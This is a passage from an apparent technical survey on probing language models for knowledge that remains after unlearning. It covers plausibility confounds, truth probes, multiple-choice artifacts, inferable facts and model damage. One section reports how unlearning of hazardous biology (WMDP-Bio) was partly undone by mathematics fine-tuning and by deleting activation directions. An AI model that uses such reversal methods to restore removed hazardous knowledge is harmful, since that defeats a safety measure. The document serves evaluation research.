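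Rupa and Andy conclude that their method reversed the probe's direction and left the information intact. Leave-one-out testing suggests another possible explanation. Their method pulls the memorized texts and their controls together, and it trains on the whole pool of texts, including the one later held out from the probe. If it made the class averages nearly equal over the pool, a probe trained on all but one pair would tend to get the last pair backwards, as in the example with differences of +2, −1 and −1. The result for GPT-2 Medium fits this explanation. There they trained nothing and only deleted two directions along which the classes differed, which can make averages equal but can't reverse a signal. The probe's raw accuracy still fell to 0.061.

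If this is what happened, the reversed probe would work on the texts used in the procedure but fail on new ones. Testing it on memorized texts that neither the method nor the probe had used would show whether this is the case. Without that test, a corrected accuracy near 1 after this kind of training is weak evidence of retention, and a raw accuracy near 0 is no evidence of removal.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

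A removal control can also test whether the model relies on what the probe detects. Rupa and Andy took the direction that their probe used at the fourth layer of Pythia-70M and deleted it from the hidden states as the model ran. The probe's advantage over the paraphrase null, averaged over the layers, fell from 0.323 to 0.193, but the model still recited the texts. No text's log-probability fell by more than 0.116 nats per token, a drop that would lower the MIT license's average probability per token from 54% to 48%. Prediction of new text worsened by only 0.025 nats.

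The probe therefore depended on a direction that the model barely needed for recitation. A developer who deleted that direction and saw the probe's score drop could conclude that the model had forgotten the license when it could still recite it. The experiment doesn't show that recitation is independent of everything a probe could decode, because it removed only one direction at one layer. The probe's advantage had partly returned by the last layer, so the later layers must have rebuilt some of the signal from what was left.

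In BERT, the layer where a label is easiest to decode is often not the layer where the label is most useful to the model. Linear probes identify parts of speech best in the earlier layers. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer at a time, erasing it before layer 8 barely hurt the model's predictions, and erasing it at layer 11 hurt them most. A researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy and removed the information there would have underestimated how much BERT relies on it.

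## Plausibility: when a probe reads what sounds true

Plausibility is how likely a statement sounds given general patterns of language and the world, whether or not it is true. A model that was never trained on a fact may still represent it as more plausible than the alternatives, and a probe can use that difference to pick the right answer.

A statement's plausibility can differ from its truth. "Napoleon was unusually short" sounds right but is false, because he was about average height for his time, while "The University of Oxford is older than the Aztec Empire" sounds wrong but is true. Plausibility also differs from common belief. Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues (2024), in *PROBELM*, give the example of the round Earth, which they consider highly plausible given what was known in ancient times, even though few people then accepted it.

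The probability that a model gives a text is a third thing again. Its logarithm is a sum over the tokens:

log P(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

Plausible statements tend to get a higher total probability, but short sentences, common words and good grammar also tend to raise it. "The cat sat on the mat" and "The feline reposed upon the rug" describe nearly the same scene, and a model gives the second a much lower probability.

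### A treaty that never existed

Suppose a researcher invents the Treaty of Halmere, a fishing agreement between Belgium and the Netherlands signed in 1926. The treaty appears in no model's training data. The researcher writes a true statement with the date 1926 and a false one with the date 1226, and does the same for 99 other invented treaties. A probe trained on statements about real treaties might classify 95% of these statements correctly, because the model has learned enough history to represent a Belgian treaty of 1226 as implausible.

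Now the researcher replaces each absurd date with one a few years from the true date, such as 1922. Because the facts are invented, nothing in the model favors 1926 over 1922, and the probe's score falls to about 50%. Changing only the false statements lowered the score by 45 points.

Absurd dates would make a retention test on real treaties as insensitive as the easy Harry Potter questions may have been. A reference model that was never exposed to the treaties would also score about 95%, leaving only 5 percentage points in which to detect stored knowledge.

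Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark that works like the invented treaties but uses real events. For each model they collected facts added to Wikidata, a public database, after the model's training data ended. They paired each new fact with ten less plausible alternatives and had the model rank all eleven by how well it predicted the text. In their example, a model with data up to 25 July 2011 has to guess a new nationality for the Brazilian footballer Marcelo, who had played for a Spanish club since 2007. "Spanish" is the most plausible answer, and he became a Spanish citizen the next day. Larger models generally produced better rankings, and rankings got worse as the gap between a model's data and the events grew. Models that knew facts more accurately were not always better at the ranking, which suggests that the two abilities are partly separate.

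### The case for a truth direction

Some researchers think that probes can detect truth itself. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple, uncontroversial statements, for example about which country a city is in, and looked for a single direction in the hidden states that separates the true ones from the false ones. Their mass-mean probe takes the difference between the two class averages,

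θ = (average hidden state of true statements) − (average hidden state of false statements)

and scores a new statement by θ·h. Probes trained on one of their datasets worked well on others. When they shifted the hidden states of false statements along θ, the model became more likely to call those statements true, so the model seems to use the direction as well as carry it.

They also tested whether the probes were only detecting probable text by training other probes on ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes beat chance on statements about cities, where true statements also tend to be more probable, but they generally did much worse than probes trained on true and false statements. They did especially badly on negated statements, where the false version is often more probable. For example, a model is likely to continue "Paris is not in" with a country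 connected to Paris, and "France" makes the statement false.

This is good evidence that a truth probe reads more than the probability of the text, but the probe could still be reading plausibility. Suppose there is a Russian city called Novorudinsk that no model has read about. From the spelling alone, a model could represent "Novorudinsk is in Russia" as probably true and "Novorudinsk is not in Russia" as probably false. A probe could then classify both correctly, and pass the test with negated statements, even though the model has no stored fact about the city. Even a probe that perfectly tracked what the model takes to be true wouldn't show whether the model remembered the answer or guessed it.

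### Negation, context and new tasks

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubted that the probes track truth at all. They rebuilt two earlier kinds of truth probe and found that these failed on negated versions of the same statements, even when the training data included negated statements. They also argued on conceptual grounds that a probe trained on labeled statements can learn any property that matches the labels, and that many properties, including being commonly believed, correlate with truth in a model's training data.

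Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that such failures often come from the language model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, worked on four for Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

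Bao and colleagues count a probe as working if its AUROC is above 0.5, which is a generous criterion, but the failures are informative. The affirmative and negated sets cover the same facts, so a probe that had learned only whether two things belong together, such as Paris and France, would rank the negated statements backwards and score below 0.5. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. On statements about animals, these probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes therefore depend on something the model learned in training, but that could be plausibility rather than facts.

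The text before a statement can also change the reading. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, trained probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models and tested each statement after different premises. One statement describes a picture: "The children are wet." Its premise is that four children are playing in some water, which should raise the probe's estimate. An unrelated premise or a string of random characters should leave the estimate alone. Schouten and colleagues measured how far it moved anyway:

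error = |p(statement after the irrelevant text) − p(statement alone)| / premise effect

The premise effect is the change caused by the relevant premise, so an error of 1 means irrelevant text changed the probe's output as much as relevant text did. The probes responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant text often changed their output too, by an amount that depended on the layer, the model and the data. In a retention test, the question template and any worked examples in the prompt are context of this kind, so a researcher should keep them identical for every model.

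Probes also generalize unevenly between tasks. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The probe classified 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so what it had learned was mostly specific to TruthfulQA. When Liu and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of more than 40 datasets, accuracy on new kinds of task rose to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since about ten examples per dataset were enough for good results.

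These findings do not rule out that a probe could find a truth direction in capable models, provided its training data is varied enough to separate truth from features that usually accompany it.

### Falsehoods that people once believed

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to study what happens inside a model when it plays a historical character. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters, such as Darwin. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They matched these by topic with falsehoods that the character would have rejected.

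The probe was trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data, and its scores are scaled so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Fine-tuning Llama on a character's answers made it play the role convincingly but raised the score of the old beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that are true today and that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86.

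Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief, and that the old beliefs are plausible-sounding falsehoods, unlike those the probe was trained on. Their own figures support the warning. If the score was 0.43 after a rise of 0.05, it was about 0.38 before the fine-tuning, more than a third of the way from false to true. The matched falsehoods scored nearly as high, so historical belief explains little of the score. A likelier explanation is that the probe's false training statements were crude errors, such as a city placed in the wrong country, and that it scores subtler errors as less false.

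They also trained a separate probe to distinguish the falsehoods a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), as expected for two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. This is evidence that the truth probe doesn't simply detect what people of the period believed.

A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because two probes at right angles can still give similar scores. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state have a correlation of 0.9, and each probe reads only a different one of them. The cosine between the probes is 0, but their scores also have a correlation of 0.9. To check whether two probes measure different things, a researcher has to compare their scores on the same statements. A cosine near zero with the direction for period beliefs also doesn't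 test the likelihood explanation, since that would require a direction for likelihood itself.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their truth probe on plain text and tested it on statements formatted as chat messages. On Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance at layers 24 to 30. Some kinds of fine-tuning also rotated the truth direction. After training that made the model broadly malicious, the cosine between the old and new truth probes was only about 0.58. Unlearning might also rotate this direction, so a probe trained on the original model could miss facts that a probe trained on the unlearned model would find.

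### Separating truth from plausibility

The most direct remedy is to write statements that cross truth with plausibility. For a test on chemistry, a researcher would need four kinds of statement:

- True and likely-sounding: "Table salt dissolves in water."
- True and unlikely-sounding: "Gallium, a metal, can melt in a person's hand."
- False and likely-sounding: "Window glass is a liquid that flows slowly."
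- False and unlikely-sounding: "Table salt is a gas at room temperature."

Suppose a probe calls the following shares of each kind true:

| | Sounds likely | Sounds unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 40% |
| False | 60% | 10% |

A careless test set would consist mostly of true statements that sound likely and false ones that sound unlikely, and the probe would get 90% of these right. It would get only 40% of the other two kinds right. The probe responds to truth, but more strongly to plausibility. Within each column, it is 30 percentage points more likely to call a statement true if the statement is true, and within each row, it is 50 points more likely to do so if the statement sounds likely.

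Sturgeon and colleagues sort statements by whether they are true today and whether they were accepted in the character's time. A researcher could use the same layout but replace historical acceptance with plausibility ratings from people who don't know the subject.

When crossing is impractical, the researcher can use matching instead. For each true statement, they pick a false version to which the model gives about the same average log-probability per token. Averaging keeps length from dominating the comparison. If "Gallium melts at 30 °C" averages −1.9, and the false candidates are 300 °C at −1.8 and 30,000 °C at −5.0, the researcher would use 300 °C. A probe then can't succeed merely by detecting which statement the model assigns a higher probability.

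Matching on the tested model's own log-probability, however, removes the facts that the model has learned best. A model that has learned gallium's melting point will give "30 °C" a much higher probability than any wrong temperature, so no false version will match and the researcher will drop the item. Unlearning complicates matching further, because many methods work by lowering the probability of the target statements. It is safer to compute the log-probabilities on a reference model that was never exposed to the target material, so that they can't reflect that material, and to use the same matched pairs for every model.

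Log-probability can also compete with the probe as a predictor. The researcher finds the threshold on log-probability that best separates true from false statements in the training set, applies it to the test set, and compares the result with the probe's. Liu and colleagues did this on TruthfulQA, where the threshold classified 56.0% of answers correctly and their probe 82.3%. That is a wide margin, but the same probe fell nearly to chance on other datasets, so beating log-probability doesn't establish that a probe reads truth. A stricter version fits a classifier on both numbers together,

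p(true) = σ(a·ℓ + b·s + c)

where ℓ is the log-probability, s is the probe's score and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds information if this classifier predicts new statements better than one that uses ℓ alone. As with matching, ℓ from the tested model already reflects some of what it knows, and ℓ from a never-exposed reference does not.

A last safeguard is to add to the test invented facts whose truth can't be guessed from general patterns. The researcher invents treaties and draws the true and false date of each at random from the same range. The probe should score 50% on these items, with a standard error of about 3.5 points for 200 statements. If it scores 62%, the way the researcher wrote the items reveals the labels, and the real facts written by the same method probably have the same flaw.

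### A case where the confound was small

Plausibility doesn't always distort a probe by much. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, fitted mass-mean probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. One of their benchmarks has a plausible and an implausible version of each dataset, and every implausible sentence pairs a verb with something that makes no sense, as in "The rock wrote the sandwich". Probes fitted on plausible sentences lost an average of only 1.06 percentage points on the implausible ones. The change for individual models ranged from a gain of 0.57 points to a loss of 4.34.

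Li and Kim also set likelihood against grammaticality in the data used to fit the probes. They took the grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth, so a probe that relied on probability would learn to give the wrong answer. The largest loss for any model was 3.19 points, and some models gained. In a third check, they took a probe's direction θ and the direction φ that separates sentences by some other property, such as truth or plausibility, and removed the overlap:

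θ′ = θ − [(θ·φ)/(φ·φ)]φ

The probes worked about as well afterwards. But removing a direction averaged from other grammar datasets made them useless, which confirms that the procedure can remove a signal when there is one.

Grammar is easier to separate from plausibility than truth is. A grammatical sentence can make no sense, and the benchmarks often use pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, so both sentences have nearly the same content. Changing a true statement into a false one changes its content and usually its plausibility. The one-point loss therefore shouldn't be assumed for truth probes, but Li and Kim's method of fitting a probe with likelihood working against the label would transfer directly.

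### Options that give themselves away

In multiple-choice questions, the correct option can sound more plausible because question writers often make it longer and more precise than the wrong ones. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. That is higher than the 41% in the invented chemistry case, so a probe on this benchmark could well be measuring only length.

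The researchers also gave three models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout (a later Meta model) 51.4%, and OLMo 2 32B (from the Allen Institute for AI) 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before the benchmark came out in March 2024, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. Of the 1,273 questions, the researchers removed the 405 that all three models got right and kept the other 868 as a screened set.

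Some questions in the screened set can still be answered from the options alone, because screening kept any question that at least one of the three models got wrong. Llama 3.3's 54.7% is about 696 correct answers. Screening removed 405 of these, leaving about 291 among the 868 remaining questions, so the model could still answer 34% of the screened set without seeing the questions. The corresponding figures are about 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2.

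Screening also has the opposite fault of removing questions that measure knowledge, since picking an answer from the options alone may take a good deal of it. One removed question asks what an enzyme does during influenza replication. The correct option is the longest, but it also describes how the virus copies its genome, so a model that has read some virology could recognize it without seeing the question.

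The researchers built a second set as a cloze test, in which the model reads the question with one candidate answer at a time. The answer with the highest log-probability, corrected for length, counts as the model's choice. They used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with an option like "Both A and C", which left 1,076. Because the model never sees the options together, it can't choose one because it stands out from the others.

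### How filtering changes the score in each format

*Deep Ignorance* reports scores in each format for models that differ only in whether their developers filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. The scores are for the models' own answers, and random guessing would score 25% in every row.

| Questions | Number | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four-option questions | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
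| Those answerable from the options alone | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Screened set | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Completion-style set | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The model trained with the strong filter never saw the flagged documents but still scores 15 points above chance on the full question set, so the filter appears to let some biology knowledge through. On the completion-style set, however, neither filtered model is clearly better than chance. Most of the 15 points therefore seem to depend on seeing the options side by side. A probe score of 40% on four-option questions, also 15 points above chance, would be equally weak evidence of retained biology.

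On the screened set, the filtered models still score about 9 or 10 points above chance. Some of this margin must come from the remaining options that can be guessed without the tested knowledge. General biology that the filter left in the training data could explain the rest. The paper reports slightly different scores for this set elsewhere (43.0%, 35.4% and 34.0%), but the differences don't affect the comparison.

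The effect of exposure also depends on the format. The unfiltered model beats the strongly filtered one by 8.5 points on the screened set and 11.9 on the completion-style set, but by 24.2 on the questions that the three models could answer from the options alone. This larger gap suggests that the unfiltered model used its knowledge of biology on those questions, perhaps to rule out wrong options, because filtering biology should have made little difference if they tested only an ability to spot the longest option. For the weak filter, the gap is 16.5 points on these questions and 9.3 on the screened set, but that difference could be due to chance. Discarding every guessable question may therefore remove some of the best evidence of retention.

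Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. Training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 additional multiple-choice items from a general exam benchmark, with the flagged biology removed, raised both models' scores on the screened set by only about 2 points, and the gap between them remained.

They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with instructions to make them hard for non-experts who hadn't read the abstract. Without the abstract, the filtered model scored close to chance. A model that was never exposed to the material can therefore score near 25% on questions written to be hard to guess, even when the prompt includes all four options.

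A final experiment in the paper most resembles probing. The researchers searched for a small change to the models' activations that would make them answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to other questions. The change raised the filtered models' scores on four-option questions but not on completion-style ones. The researchers suspect that it taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice tests. A probe trained on labeled four-option questions has at least as much opportunity to learn such a trick. To check for this, a researcher can train a second probe on the options without the questions and test the main probe on one answer at a time, with correct and incorrect answers of similar length.

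## General competence: when the answer can be worked out

A model can sometimes infer an answer it was never taught. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter books. A model that has learned who their parents are can conclude that they are siblings, even if a developer kept every statement of that fact out of the training data. If it does so while processing a question, its hidden states may contain the answer, and a probe can predict it correctly even though the model retained no knowledge of the fact itself.

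When a model can work out the answer, its score may not come from exposure to the target material. Plausibility raises the same problem, but a model can work out the right answer even when it sounds no likelier than the wrong ones.

### Deduction, elimination and shared patterns

A model may be able to deduce a removed fact from others that the developer had no reason to remove. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same title as Reisizadeh and colleagues' *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, imagine a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If it retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can deduce the answer. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* uses a less reliable rule, that if a woman's husband is a child's father, the child is hers. The rule fails for stepmothers, but it would still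 help a probe, which only has to be right more often than chance.

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong options. Suppose a question asks who wrote an obscure opera that premiered in 1790, and the options are Handel, Verdi, Puccini and Salieri. A model that has read nothing about the opera can still rule out Handel, who died in 1759, Verdi, born in 1813, and Puccini, born in 1858. Ruling out only some of the wrong options also raises the score. A model that ruled out two wrong options in 64% of the questions and none in the rest, then guessed among the remaining options, would score 41%, the same as in the invented chemistry case.

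The target material may also follow patterns that appear in permitted text. If a developer deletes every page containing the Esperanto word "fenestroj" (windows), the model can still form it from "fenestro", because every Esperanto noun takes the same plural ending.

Plausibility controls miss these cases. People who know nothing about opera might rate all four composers as equally likely, and a classifier that sees only the options can't use the date of the premiere. Randomly drawn invented facts show whether the wording of the items reveals the labels, but the model has no related facts from which to work out the date of an invented treaty. Matching true and false statements by the log-probability that a never-exposed model gives them helps more, but it controls only for reasoning that affects those probabilities, and hidden states can contain information that the probabilities don't reflect.

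### How much the related facts reveal

Wei and colleagues tested how often related facts give a deleted one away. From each of two models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, they took 200 facts that the model knew and applied several unlearning methods. They then asked the unlearned model about facts connected to each target, in chains of up to three steps, and kept those it still affirmed with reasonable confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini received only these facts and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they implied the target. The measure of unlearning is the average of

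(rating before − rating after) / rating before

A fall from 5 to 2 therefore counts as 0.6. When Wei and colleagues included the related facts as well as the target, the measured effect of unlearning shrank by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half of them. For example, the effect of one version of SCRUB on Qwen dropped from 0.715 to 0.516. In another case, a model had become unsure that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to the building, so the judge could infer the connection.

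The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets. However, the judge combined the facts, which the tested model may never do. The model also has less opportunity to combine them than the judge had. A probe normally uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written out any reasoning, so any deduction has to happen inside the layers. If the model reasons in writing first, the hidden state may carry the conclusion, so the prompt should not allow written reasoning before the probed token.

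Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that hidden states contain more of the related material than the model's answers do. They asked Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B for facts connected to 100 Harry Potter target facts each, and also translated intermediate hidden states into words to find people and things missing from the answers. This raised the share of target facts with at least one valid supporting chain from 76% to 93% for Gemma and from 91% to 96% for Qwen. The layers that a probe would use therefore often contained the supporting material, but the experiment doesn't show that they combined it into the target fact.

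### An unexposed model that still answers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, found that this problem also affects TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, even though its facts are invented. They used TOFU's largest set of facts to forget, 400 questions about 20 authors. The reference was Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on all the other authors. They asked each question directly and in five indirect versions that left out the author's name.

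OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaked the deleted information. Under its instructions, an answer counted as a leak only if it matched specific content in the correct answer, the question didn't contain that content, and the tested model could not plausibly have produced it without having seen the correct answer.

| Model | Leaks on direct questions | Leaks on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
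| Original, trained on all authors | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Reference, never saw the 20 authors | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |

The reference model gave 95 direct answers that the judge classified as ones only an exposed model could give. One question asked what inspiration the writer Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku. The correct answer mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life, and the reference model's answer was its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. Another question asked whether Aysha Al-Hashim had ever ventured outside her usual genre, and the reference model correctly named historical fiction.

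Kim and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the authors to forget and the authors to keep. They think fine-tuning on the kept authors taught the reference model biases that run through the whole dataset, which often led it to the right answer. They describe some of the correct answers as hard to infer without explicit knowledge, but the examples they print are fairly generic. The questions can also hint at the answers, since asking whether a writer has tried other genres suggests that she has. The judge could be too lenient with vague answers as well. Whatever the cause, an auditor without the reference model would have counted about a quarter of the answers as retained knowledge in a model that had none.

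The reference also changes how to interpret the unlearned models' results. On direct questions, RMU leaks far less than a model that never saw the authors, which can't mean that it forgot them more thoroughly. Its answers were mostly incoherent, and the reference model gave their tokens an average probability of about 0.0001, compared with 0.86 for its own answers. On indirect questions, RMU leaks almost as much as the original model, so it kept much of the knowledge.

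All these figures come from written answers, and a probe could score higher or lower on the same questions. With TOFU, a researcher would naturally train the probe on the authors to keep, which might teach it the same shared patterns. The probe could then score well above chance on the reference model even though the facts are invented.

### Does an inferable answer count as retained?

Suppose a company removes a customer's occupation from a model's training data, but the model can infer it from articles she has published. Whether the model has retained her occupation depends on why the company removed it.

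*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two purposes of unlearning. For privacy, unlearning removes the influence of particular training data, and the result is judged against a model retrained without that data. For content regulation, the developer wants to remove certain information regardless of which data it came from.

The argument for counting inferable answers depends on the second purpose. The customer gains little if her occupation can still be inferred and revealed in the model's answers, and someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't care how it reaches a dangerous answer. Wei and colleagues therefore call a fact unlearned only if a strong adversary can't infer it from the model's other knowledge. Kim and colleagues also reject the reference model as the goal and aim instead to minimize leaks in the model's answers.

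The case against starts from the limits of removal. Shumailov and colleagues describe a toy model that knows that tigers are big, striped cats and that zebras are big, striped animals that gallop. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has every feature needed to describe one, and removing the stripes would damage what it knows about zebras. Wang and colleagues measured this kind of damage on Gemma, using a version of NPO that also trains on facts to keep. Deleting only the targets left 93% of the model's answers about neighboring facts unchanged, but deleting all the supporting facts as well left only 20% unchanged. Deleting a small set of supporting facts, chosen to break every chain they had found, left 84% unchanged but weakened the chains much less than deleting all the supporting facts did.

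It is also unclear which supporting facts to delete. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* used invented families, and more than half of the facts about them had between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of deletions, each enough to stop the fact from being deduced.

Examining a model also isn't always enough to determine what it should still be able to infer after a deletion. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that an algorithm given only the model and the examples to forget can't always match retraining, because different training sets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. Suppose a learner separates small numbers from large ones by storing the smallest large number it has seen. It stores 3 whether the large numbers in its training data are 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. If the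 3 is deleted, the retrained learner would store 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. Similarly, whether a model should still be able to work out a deleted fact depends on the rest of its training data.

For estimating retained knowledge, the case against counting inferable answers is stronger, because counting them would mean that the TOFU reference model had retained facts about authors it was never trained on. A safety team deciding whether to release a model should instead look at everything the model can do, including what it can infer. Whether to count inferable answers mostly stops mattering when the supporting facts are themselves meant to be removed. For example, a developer who set out to remove everything about the Weasley family has failed if the model can still name Ron's parents.

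### When unlearning damages the model

So far we have assumed that unlearning leaves the model's general competence unchanged. But unlearning can make a model worse at everything, including the target questions. Later training can repair the damage, and the resulting rise in the target score may look like the return of hidden knowledge.

In a 2026 study published on an online forum, a researcher tested six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each was made with a different method that aimed to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. The researcher fine-tuned each unlearned version on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and measured its accuracy before and after on WMDP-Bio and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on both benchmarks.

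| Method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |

GradDiff trains the model to predict the target text badly and other text well. Before the mathematics training, the GradDiff model scored at chance on MMLU, so it could no longer answer ordinary exam questions, and its 26.4% on WMDP-Bio was no evidence that it had forgotten biology in particular. The training raised its score by 29.8 points on MMLU and 27.7 on WMDP-Bio. The researcher concluded that the rise on WMDP-Bio might reflect a general recovery. But school mathematics can't have taught the model any virology, so it must have drawn on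 biology that was still in its weights. Some of that may have been ordinary biology that a model never trained on the hazardous material would also know.

The RMU version gained 41.4 points on WMDP-Bio while losing 3.3 on MMLU. General recovery can't explain this, so RMU must have suppressed something specific to the biology questions. The same reasoning applies more weakly to ILU-RMU and NPO. The score of 69.5% is close to the original 73.2%, but the study had no model that was never exposed to the target material, so we can't tell how much of the score came from that material.

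The researcher also tried to undo the unlearning without further training. For each unlearned version, they computed the average difference between its hidden states and the original model's on the target topic, then deleted that direction as the model ran. This closed 57% of the gap to the original WMDP-Bio score for RMU, 61% for ILU-RMU, 64% for NPO and 19% for IDK-AP, while MMLU stayed flat. Deleting random directions had no significant effect. GradDiff showed no confirmed recovery, which would be expected if its low score came from broad damage that deleting a single direction could not repair. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results from several layers and settings.

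A higher multiple-choice score also didn't always mean a better answer. After deleting the direction, the researcher had the RMU and ILU-RMU versions write out responses to questions on which their choice had changed. The written reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. Otherwise it contradicted the choice, failed to support it, or made no sense. On questions that the versions answered correctly both before and after the deletion, the figures were 63% and 60%, so much of the confusion came from the damage done by unlearning rather than from the attempt to reverse it. The original model's reasoning contradicted its choice only about 7% of the time. The NPO version wrote incoherent text whatever the input, so its higher WMDP-Bio score is hard to interpret.

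These percentages are consistent with samples of 30 responses, which would give each a standard error of about 9 points. The differences between 40% and 63% and between 47% and 60% could therefore be due to chance. The study covers one family of models and one fine-tuning dataset. One researcher classified the responses, and the results come from a forum post that hasn't been peer reviewed. The difference between GradDiff and RMU is large enough to hold despite these weaknesses, but the 40% to 47% range is rough.

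None of these tests used a linear probe. Because a probe has its own weights, it can avoid damage to a model's last layers, but it can't avoid damage to the hidden states it reads, as happened with the image classifier unlearned with UNSIR.

### Matched questions that nobody tried to remove

To separate damage from forgetting, a researcher can run the same probe on untargeted questions. In the invented chemistry case, these could be about another family of chemicals that the developer wanted the model to still know about. They should match the target questions in format, length, number of options and type of fact, and the original model should score about the same on both sets.

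Suppose the probe scores 65% on the target questions and 66% on the untargeted ones on the original model, and 41% on the target questions on the unlearned model. If its score on the untargeted questions is now 42%, both scores have fallen by 24 points, and the probe has mostly measured general damage. If its score on the untargeted questions is 65%, nearly all of the loss is specific to the target. The researcher should repeat both measurements after any further training, since a rise in both scores suggests the training repaired the model.

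The choice of untargeted questions matters a great deal. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds sets of them at graded distances from each topic to forget. For the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the closest set contains questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Another has the same form as the target questions but different content, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters. A third shares words with the target, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest point in the ocean. The last covers general knowledge. The tested models were versions of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct that had unlearned the disaster using questions from an earlier benchmark.

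| Model | General knowledge | Same form | Shared words | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 36% | 70% | 44% |
| GradDiff | 64% | 6% | 42% | 0% |
| NPO | 85% | 26% | 58% | 16% |
| RMU | 84% | 34% | 56% | 0% |

A test of general knowledge alone would show almost no damage from RMU or NPO, but models treated with either method lost most or all of their other facts about the shuttle. MMLU has the same weakness as a control in the six-model study, because its average could hide a loss confined to ordinary biology. A recovery of that biology would then look like a recovery of the hazardous material. The damage from unlearning can also be indiscriminate. One question in the shared-words set asks for the first letter to appear a second time in "Challenger", which is L. Of the six unlearning methods, only Peleg and colleagues' own left the model able to answer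 it.

The closest set isn't always the best control, because a researcher could disagree with the developer about where the target ends. If facts about the shuttle help the model work out facts about the disaster, the developer may have intended to remove some of the shuttle facts too. Comparing scores at several distances from the target avoids relying on one choice.

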